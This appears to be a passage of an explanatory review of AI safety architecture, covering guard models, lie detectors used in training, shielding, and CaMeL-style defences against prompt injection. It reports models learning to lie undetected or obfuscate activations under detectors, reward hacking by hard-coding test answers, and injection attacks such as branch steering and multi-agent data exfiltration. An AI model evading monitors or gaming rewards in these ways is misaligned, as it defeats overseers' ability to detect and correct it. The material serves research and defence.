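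In another experiment, one stream was trained to audit a solution while a second stream was still writing it. On logic problems, this was about as accurate as solving first and reflecting afterwards, and it cut the delay by over 40%. On competition mathematics, however, the modest gains in accuracy came mostly from corrected formatting rather than substantive checking. A stream can therefore imitate an auditor fluently and look useful without finding mistakes in the reasoning.

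All this training was supervised, so the experiments do not show whether the roles would last under reinforcement learning. A reward for the answer would also train the sceptic's stream, and because all the streams share parameters, feedback could spill over by both routes. Su and colleagues hope to avoid concealment by training auditing streams alongside the solution rather than against it, but the mask would not prevent an answer-only reward from changing those streams.

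### Branches that cannot read each other

Other designs do keep streams apart while a model follows several lines of reasoning on the same problem, then merge them. *Visual Para-Thinker* (2026) defines isolation to mean that a path's internal states and output must not depend on the content, or even the existence, of any parallel path. Its mask enforces this by letting a token in a path read only the shared context and earlier tokens of the same path. A token in the final summary can read everything before it. *ParaThinker* (2025) uses the same two phases.

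The architecture guarantees this separation of information whatever parameters training produces, provided that the position numbers are isolated too. Rewriting path 2 then cannot change a word of path 1 before the merge. If path 2's numbering started where path 1's stopped, the model could infer path 1's length while generating path 2. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, therefore change both the mask and the position numbers in the isolated version of their model.

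Isolation prevents one path from copying another's mistake, which can happen in a multi-stream model. It does not make the paths' errors independent, because the same parameters generate every path from the same prompt, so three paths that agree may all be making the same mistake. Isolation also makes coordination somewhat harder. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) cites findings that parallel instances coordinate faster when they can read each other's thoughts as they are written.

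In some of these systems, the model also decides where the isolation applies. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) trains its model with reinforcement learning and builds the mask from tags the model writes to mark where each parallel step begins and ends. Fixed code separates whatever is inside the tags, but training can change when the model writes them and what it puts inside them.

Parallel-R1 offers the most direct evidence of how reinforcement learning affects such branches. The researchers first taught a model the format on easy arithmetic problems, then trained it with rewards on harder mathematics. Early in training, the model used its branches to explore different solutions. Later, although the format had stayed the same, it used them mainly to check an answer in several ways.

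The mask can keep two branches apart, but in this system the model also needed an incentive to open them. Zheng and colleagues worried that a reward for correct answers alone might lead the model to abandon branching, and they found the best balance by alternating that reward with one that encouraged parallel thinking.

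## Guard models and what happens when training meets them

The parallel branches of one model use the same parameters, so they can all make the same mistake. A guard model judges another model's inputs, outputs or internal states and can flag or block them. Because it has its own parameters, developers hope it will catch errors that the first model cannot recognise.

### How many errors get past two models

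Suppose a model makes a harmful error in 1% of cases, and its guard has a blind spot that covers 5% of cases. If the blind spot is independent of the model's errors, the guard misses 5% of those errors, so an error gets through in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of all cases, or 1 in 2,000. If all the model's errors fall inside the blind spot, the guard misses all of them, and an error gets through in 1 case in 100.

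Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers everything between these extremes. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, both models fail in this share of cases:

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 1% and 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a joint error rate of 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0217 = 0.0027, or about 1 in 375. That is more than five times the rate with an independent guard.

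Gorbett and colleagues measured higher correlations. They had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and used a probe to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet pairs from different families both accepted a false statement about as often as pairs from the same family (8.9% versus 9.8% with one kind of probe, and 8.9% versus 8.4% with another). At such high error rates, much of the overlap happens by chance, so a guard's accuracy matters at least as much as its family. This may not hold for more accurate pairs. In the example with rates of 1% and 5%, a correlation of 0.26 would account for over 90% of the errors that get through.

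*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a clearer family effect. A model that grades other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It tends to overrate models from its own provider or family most. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one, so buying a guard from another company does not reliably provide independent errors.

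Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both label "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, they share at least one error. Counting such cases gives a minimum number of shared errors. But the count misses every case in which both models label the false statement true and the true one false, and most errors are of that kind in models that rarely give contradictory answers.

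### What deployed guards catch and cost

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the best-documented guards in use. They screen for exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a written set of rules, called a constitution. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

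*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe scores each exchange while the guarded model is writing, which takes almost no extra computation because the probe reuses activity the model has already computed. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the question and answer together. Fixed code combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and stops the answer if the result passes a threshold.

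Testers tried to get each version to answer eight dangerous questions. The table counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Guard | Computation, relative to the earlier design | Serious attacks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks inputs and outputs separately | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
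| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is reduced computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. The robustness figure is based on a single serious attack. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have expected 3.7 such attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

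In the new guard, the probe's scores on attempted attacks were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Gorbett and colleagues found that two probes were at least as correlated with each other as two models' written verdicts were. Mixing different kinds of guard may therefore help more than mixing model families.

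The architecture guarantees that the probe scores every exchange and that a high enough score stops the answer. But training determines the scores, so a dangerous answer may score too low to be stopped.

Guards that cover more subjects cause more false alarms. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked requests usually go to a less capable model. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it added a classifier that it acknowledged flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives the company's estimate of how often the filters trigger. That figure is per session, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% above.

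The diversions also affect measured performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a test of AI agents in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. Some safeguards were at first invisible to users, who could not report false alarms they didn't know about. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for the invisible safeguards and made its restrictions on frontier AI development visible.

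### Where the verdict goes

The same guard can have very different effects on what a model learns, depending on what developers do with its verdicts.

| Use of the guard | What its verdict changes | What can adapt to its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment only | Which answers reach users | People looking for gaps |
| Selection among models | Which trained model the developers release | The developers' search |
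| Training reward | The model's parameters | The model, at every update |
| Retraining alongside the model | The model's parameters, while new labels change the guard's | The model and the guard, in turn |

A guard used only at deployment gives the model no training signal, so the model has no opportunity to adapt to it. Developers can accidentally lose this protection, for example by using the guard's verdicts to choose data for the next round of training.

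Selection applies some optimization pressure, but much less than training does. Suppose developers have 100 candidate models, of which 20 are honest, and a test that passes 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. Then 18 honest and 8 dishonest models pass, so a model that passes has a 69% chance of being honest. If the developers instead trained every candidate until it passed, and training changed only what the test could detect, all 100 would pass but only 20 would be honest.

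Using a test to choose one of 100 models conveys less than seven bits of information about the test, whereas training can use the test's results millions of times. Selection loses some of this advantage over training if developers use each result to design the next candidate, because they are then searching for models that pass. Selection also can't help if every candidate has the same flaw.

A guard retrained alongside the model can learn from the model's new behaviour, but the guard needs labels that don't depend on the model. If both were trained on a joint reward that falls whenever the guard raises an alarm, the guard could increase the reward by approving everything. Even with good labels, the guard learns only the distinction they mark. CycleGAN was trained against networks that kept learning to recognise unrealistic images, but it still hid photographs in maps because those networks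 weren't trained to find hidden information.

### A shortcut that training can keep

A small example shows what happens when a guard's verdict enters the reward. A model can work honestly, which succeeds 40% of the time, or take a shortcut that always appears to succeed. Success earns 1, and a detected shortcut costs 1. If the guard detects a share d of shortcuts, the average rewards are

honest work: 0.4  shortcut: 1 − d

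The shortcut and honest work earn the same at 60% detection. The shortcut earns less than honest work above that rate (0.1 at 90%) and more below it (0.5 at 50%).

This threshold depends on the task. If honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, the guard must detect more than 95% of shortcuts for honest work to earn more. Doubling the penalty lowers the required detection rate but also increases the loss from each false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags a share f of honest work, and each false alarm subtracts 1 from the reward, honest work earns 0.4 − f, and d must be greater than 0.6 + f.

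Detection above the threshold does not remove the incentive to evade the guard. Let s be the share of attempts in which the model takes the shortcut. The average reward is

J = 0.4(1 − s) + s(1 − d)

and its slopes are

∂J/∂s = 0.6 − d  ∂J/∂d = −s

When 90% of shortcuts are detected (d = 0.9) and the model takes them half the time (s = 0.5), cutting shortcuts by 10 percentage points raises the reward by 0.03, while cutting detection by 10 points raises it by 0.05. Training can therefore raise the reward by making shortcuts rarer or harder to detect. The incentive to avoid detection disappears only when s reaches zero. If detection falls below 60% before then, shortcuts earn more reward on average than the alternative, and training makes them more common.

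### Lie detectors in the training process

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of these changes occurs. They built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted facts in the prompt. They trained a probe on 5% of the data to detect the lies, then used it to label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These scores imitate cheap human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless a detector alerts them.

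If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. The reward for telling the truth is 1, so lying should earn less than the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. The threshold was much higher in the experiments, where models trained with reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than roughly 70 to 75% of the lies in the original data. The calculation assumes that t stays fixed, but training shifted the models towards lies that the detector missed.

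Training with a better detector often made the model honest. One model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a detector that caught 57% lied in 93%. The training method also mattered. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself, so the model can discover which lies score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of answer pairs, which gives the model much less opportunity to explore. At realistic catch rates, models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their answers.

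Cundy and Gleave also varied the strength of KL regularization, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

R − β · Σ_y π(y | x) log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]

where R is the average reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and the sum covers all possible answers y. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The coefficient β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a change.

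For a choice between the shortcut and honest work, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

π(shortcut)/π(honest) = π₀(shortcut)/π₀(honest) × exp[(R_shortcut − R_honest)/β]

Suppose the reference model takes the shortcut 1% of the time and the guard detects half of all shortcuts, so the expected reward is 0.5 for the shortcut and 0.4 for honest behaviour. The trained model then takes the shortcut 2.7% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.01. Strong regularization can therefore keep the model mostly honest even when cheating earns slightly more reward. But if the guard could no longer detect shortcuts, their reward would rise to 1, and the model would take them about 80% of the time even with β = 0.1.

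The experiments followed this pattern. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a high β pushed the rate of lying towards zero, while values below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. The method depends on an honest reference model, since the penalty would also keep the trained model close to a dishonest one. Cundy and Gleave also point out that developers train reasoning models with ever lower values of β, so the values that worked in experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters may not be practical for frontier systems.

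Many of the undetected lies still had higher detector scores than truthful answers. A stricter threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms. This is one reason to keep a second guard out of training and use it to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

### How a detector can fail without a penalty

Cundy and Gleave assigned a higher reward to undetected lies. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines an incentive to deceive that arises from an ordinary task. A model learns to write programs through reinforcement learning and earns a reward when they pass tests. It can solve the problem or hard-code the answers the tests expect. A probe on the model's internal activity is used to detect deception, and its score can reduce the reward.

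The paper distinguishes three outcomes. The model may remain honest. It may develop an obfuscated policy, writing deceptive text that the detector does not flag. Or it may develop obfuscated activations, where it still writes deceptive text but its internal representations no longer trigger the detector.

The penalty encourages only obfuscated policies. Let D be the detector's score for an answer y and c the weight of the penalty. The policy gradient is then

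E[ (R − cD) · ∂ log π_θ(y | x)/∂θ ]

This favours answers with low scores, but it has no ∂D/∂θ term, which would change the representations so that the same answer scored lower. If developers added D to an ordinary loss and backpropagated it through the model, that term would appear, and training would change the representations directly.

Representations changed anyway. The paper found that obfuscated activations came from representation drift, the gradual change in how a model encodes information as it trains, and that this drift happened with or without a penalty. Suppose, as an invented example, that deception originally adds 2 to a probe's score and the alarm threshold is 1.5. If training rotates the direction that encodes deception by 60 degrees, the same signal adds only 2 × cos 60° = 1, which is too low to trigger the alarm. The frozen probe then misses the deception, even though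 the model may still represent it just as clearly.

So a guard that reads a model's internal activity can lose accuracy even if its developers keep it out of the reward. Freezing the probe does not prevent this, because the model it reads keeps changing. Developers can retrain the probe on fresh labelled examples after each round of training, or run the new model's answers through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe there. The second method prevents drift but needs more computation, and the new model can still learn to write text that evades the probe. Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activity, and some of their models still learned to evade it.

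*The Obfuscation Atlas* also finds that strong enough KL regularization combined with a large enough detector penalty can produce honest models. This agrees with Cundy and Gleave's results and shows that training against a detector does not always teach evasion. But this tendency depends on the training settings, and a later round with weaker regularization or a harder task could reward the shortcut again.

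### A guard trained only to predict

A guard capable enough to judge an advanced AI might develop goals of its own. To avoid this, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a Scientist AI that would explain evidence and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). As a guard, it would estimate the risk of each action another system proposed and block any whose risk passed a threshold.

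*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal argument for the design. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say, including what they say about their goals, rather than imitate it. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may add those events to the training data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

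The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it abstains. For example, if answering raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block that answer.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of randomly initialized predictors that is dangerous at any given level of training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C_bad is small because training doesn't reward coordinating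 them.

The argument explains why removing one training signal could matter, but its strength depends on two quantities that nobody has measured for a real system. There is also no finished algorithm yet for labelling the data as the design requires. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, adversarial inputs or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes the argument in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

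Consequence-invariance also applies only to the guard's training, not to the training of the system it watches. Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI could evaluate an agent during training as well as at deployment. If the guard's risk estimates were used in the agent's reward, the agent could learn to exploit errors in them, even if the guard was honest. The proposal acknowledges that an agent might hide its goals or behaviour, and suggests that stronger guarantees would need constraints on the agent's design.

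*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more general objection, with theorems showing that a separate filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. Bengio and colleagues had accepted that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, but the paper questions why anyone would then use the untrusted system. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal suggests one possible answer, which is to build the agent from the Scientist AI too. The theorems rule out perfect filtering, but they do not show how often a good filter would fail in practice. Anthropic's classifiers suggest that an imperfect guard can still make attacks much harder to find.

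No such measurements exist yet for Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to its development. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first be used to guard other companies' models.

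## Fixed checks outside the learned parts

A learned guard can stop most harmful actions, but training can steer the guarded model towards whatever the guard misses. A hard check is fixed, unlearned code that decides whether a proposed action goes ahead, and it provides the strongest case that architecture can constrain behaviour. Suppose a model handles refunds, and the payment software rejects any payment over £100. The system will then never make a larger payment, whatever parameters the model learns, as long as every payment passes through the check and the model cannot change the check's code.

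### Shielding

A check can enforce a limit on a single payment by looking only at that payment, but a check that keeps a car from driving off a cliff has to look ahead, because the car may be going too fast to stop in time while it is still on the road. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore compute the check, which they call a shield, in advance from a formal safety rule and an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do next.

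Suppose a robot on this small grid has to reach the goal and must never enter the pit.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A: floor | B: floor | C: goal |
| Bottom | D: floor | E: conveyor belt | F: pit |

The formal rule is that the robot is never in F. The model of the environment is that each move takes the robot one square, except that the belt carries it from E to F whatever it does. To find the safe squares, start with W₀, which contains every square except the pit, and repeat

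W_{k+1} = {s in W_k : some action keeps every possible next square in W_k}

The first round removes E, because every action there leads to the pit. The remaining squares each have an action that leads to another of them, so the procedure stops with W = {A, B, C, D}. The safe actions in a square s are

Safe(s) = {a : every possible next square after a is in W}

The shield therefore blocks moving down from C into the pit. It also blocks moving down from B or right from D, since both moves lead to the belt.

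Developers can enforce this in two ways. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and overrides unsafe choices. If the robot chooses "down" at B, for example, the shield might move it right instead.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. After opening the inlet valve, the controller must leave it open for at least three seconds, and up to six litres can flow in during that time. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

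The robot is provably safe because it starts in W, every square in W has a safe action, and every safe action keeps it in W. This proof doesn't depend on how the robot learns, so it applies from the first step of training. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation.

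The guarantee assumes that the abstraction covers everything that can happen in the real environment. If square B is slippery and the robot sometimes slides from it onto the belt, a shield whose model omits the slide will still let the robot move from A to B. The shield can also fail if the robot's location is misread, just as a logical rule fails when a symbol is misread.

### Inexact models and imperfect perception

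Developers rarely know an environment's true probabilities. Suppose the robot has crossed square B 20 times without slipping. The best single estimate of the risk is zero, but the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from a set of models that fit the data, so the agent is safe in the true environment with high confidence, both during and after learning. In the paper's experiments, shields built from single estimates could violate the safety requirement.

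The drawback is that such a shield is cautious. In the example, the robot would need about 300 crossings without a slip to bring the upper limit below 1%. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute the shield as the agent learns, so it can start out strict and relax later. They name balancing exploration and safety as one of the challenges. A shield that forbids crossing B stops the robot from collecting the data that would show the crossing is safe.

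*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) deal with agents that cannot perceive their state reliably. A cautious shield can allow only actions that are safe in every state the agent might be in. If a camera cannot distinguish square A from square B, the shield must forbid "down", which is safe at A but not at B. If the list of possible squares includes the true one in only 95% of readings, the proof does not cover the other 5%, so the safety of the whole system is probabilistic even though the shield's calculation is still exact.

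### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Separate streams and marked embeddings make prompt injection less likely to succeed but do not stop it, so agents that read email or web pages need a different kind of check. The programmer Simon Willison argues that a defence which catches 99% of attacks fails in security, because attackers look for the other 1%. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a design that does not rely on detection, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published that year.

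Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. Fixed code called the interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with its source and who may read it, and treats anything computed from an untrusted value as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy written by people. The policy for sending email might require the user's approval if the recipient is untrusted.

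The tags fix a flaw in Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but no record of where values came from. In that design, an instruction hidden in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant would send the message there. In CaMeL, the address has a tag showing that it came from an email, so the interpreter can stop the call.

The privileged model finishes the program before any model reads untrusted text, so an attacker cannot add a step to the program even if the quarantined model follows every instruction in that text. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity.

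Later systems extend the design:

- Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner until it asks to see them.
- Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before any tool runs. They can enforce rules that no check on a single call can express, such as that every open incident ticket must eventually be closed. If the program fails, the planner receives an example of the failure and can repair the program.
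- *SPA* (2026) keeps the tags on stored data, so that text saved during one request is still untrusted in the next.

### What an attacker can still change

Control-flow integrity fixes which steps a program contains, but not the values that pass through them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it must write branches for whatever might appear. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use text-based tools. A deceptive web page can make the quarantined model misreport the screen and so send the program down a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and it got past both defences they tried. Policies help little because a click has no fixed meaning.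 The attacker still can't add an action that the planner never wrote, but this protects less when the program already contains many actions.

Information can also escape without appearing in any message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a loop that contacts a website a secret number of times, which reveals the number to anyone who can count the requests.

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One retrieved information about job applicants from a database, an orchestrator summarised it, and a third agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to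 the third agent. That agent's planner treats the requests it receives as trusted, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant to establish which designs prevent leaks. The paper compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. An agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it beyond what the reference agent would reveal. Dongol proved that any plan is secure if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the check has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could use. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single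 call and that secrets do not affect whether the model obeys.

Small differences in a check can change what it prevents. If a user's approval covers the next email whatever it says, an attacker can use an injected instruction to send private data under that approval. Requiring approval of the exact text prevents this, but an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data match the approved reply.

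### What the checks cost

Dongol points out that a check that denies every action is trivially secure, so developers also have to measure how much useful work an agent can still do. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Developers of competing systems report much lower rates. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL reduced task completion from 63.5% to 30.0% and the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and stopped all 629 attacks.

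These lower figures may be partly due to how the competitors set up CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs a description of the format of every tool's output, because the planner has to write code for outputs it has not seen. With those descriptions, CaMeL lowered task completion on a test of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate security test, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and to zero with the separate channels between agents.

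GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test even without CaMeL. For such a model, the test shows a drawback of CaMeL and no measured benefit. The case for CaMeL then depends on attacks that the test does not include. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite evidence that stronger attacks succeed against every frontier model that others have tested.

The loss is larger for agents that use a screen. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the separation. With the separation, the agent solved 28% of them on the first attempt and 57%, the headline figure, within five attempts.

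Costa and colleagues separately measured how much the policies and the planner reduced task completion. The table gives the percentage of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
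| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the policies on, no real attack succeeded against either planner. Without them, 152 succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against the more elaborate one, FIDES. The policies therefore provide the guarantee, and FIDES recovers some of the lost performance.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes the same structure for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. A shield has all three parts on a small scale. The approach doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI system or on whether anyone can interpret it.

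The proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower limit falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. With one in a million, it is still 99.9%.

One objection is that nobody can specify harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifying harm is difficult in open-ended settings, but they note that engineers already write narrower specifications, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a machine within a safe range. They also suggest that neural networks could represent concepts that are hard to define, but the check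 would then contain a learned part that can be wrong.

Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that for unpredictable people it can list many possible behaviours, with the system required to be safe under all of them. This is sound, but it can rule out useful actions, as it does for the robot that cannot tell A from B. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a plan needs accurate predictions only for the actions it includes, whereas a guarantee must cover everything the system is allowed to do. A better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit.

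Recent work has concentrated on cases where the model and the specification can be precise. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the proposal appeared, has a £59 million programme in this area. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and physical systems. It is also funding security software with machine-checked proofs that hold under stated assumptions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit for producing such proofs. Proving properties of software is more tractable than proving that a general assistant will never cause harm, because programming languages have exact rules, unlike human society. Formally verifiable learned world models are still mainly a research proposal, set out in *Foundation World Models for Agents that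 Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026).

### How behaviour and rules shift around a sound check

Training cannot weaken a fixed rule, but it can teach an agent the most rewarding behaviour that the rule allows, even if that behaviour defeats the rule's purpose. Suppose developers reward the refund agent for satisfied customers, and a customer wants £250. The agent can learn to make payments of £100, £100 and £50, each of which passes the check. A running budget, one of the checks in Dongol's framework, would stop this, but the agent would then learn whatever works best under the budget.

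Shielding also shows that a system can behave safely without learning to be safe. Suppose the robot keeps choosing "down" at B, and the shield keeps moving it right to the goal. If developers credit the reward to the robot's original choice, "down" earns as much as "right", so training doesn't discourage it. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the unsafe choice, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training, because without it the robot may go onto the belt.

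Costa and colleagues found a case in which their policy permitted unwanted behaviour. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it sees a suspicious transaction. The policy blocks the change once the planner has read untrusted text, which includes the transaction descriptions. GPT-4o skipped the descriptions, decided that a transaction was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. It had read only trusted data, so the policy allowed the change. GPT-4o had not been trained against this policy, so it had not learned to exploit the gap. But a reward for completed tasks would reinforce such decisions, because reading the descriptions would block the password change.

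People can also change the rules. Costa and colleagues' strict policy prevents an assistant from adding a meeting to a calendar after its planner has read anything untrusted. They suggest an exception for yes-or-no answers, because a single bit is unlikely to contain a harmful instruction. That is reasonable, but an attacker can still choose the answer and so decide whether the assistant adds the meeting. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and colleagues (2026) observe that systems that track information often include exceptions to their guarantees to stay usable, and argue that reviewers should examine those exceptions. Tallam and Miller propose looser checks for low-risk actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues both ran their experiments without data policies.

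The CaMeL paper warns that people who must approve too many actions may start approving everything. In its experiments with the basic planner, an assistant completed 93.3% of Slack tasks without policies and 20.0% with them. A drop that large could tempt users to loosen the rules, but the experiments didn't measure how often they would, because the benchmark had no users who could switch the policies off.

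## Limiting which parameters a training signal can change

A hard check limits what a trained system can do, but training can still change anything the system has learned. Designers can also build the separation into the training code, so that a loss or reward updates only some of the parameters or is credited to only some of the decisions. The finished system may then have no identifiable internal boundary.

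### Freezing a part and stopping a gradient

Joint training of the two-part system y = f(g(x)) repeats two updates, where η is the size of each step:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

φ ← φ − η · ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂φ

Freezing f removes only the first update, so g keeps adapting to the fixed f. Freezing g removes the second update, but f can still learn from a fixed signal.

Stopping the gradient at the interface is more selective. The designer gives f the value sg(h), where sg returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero in training. The loss L then cannot change g, but g can still learn from its own loss, as the encoder does when developers train a concept model independently.

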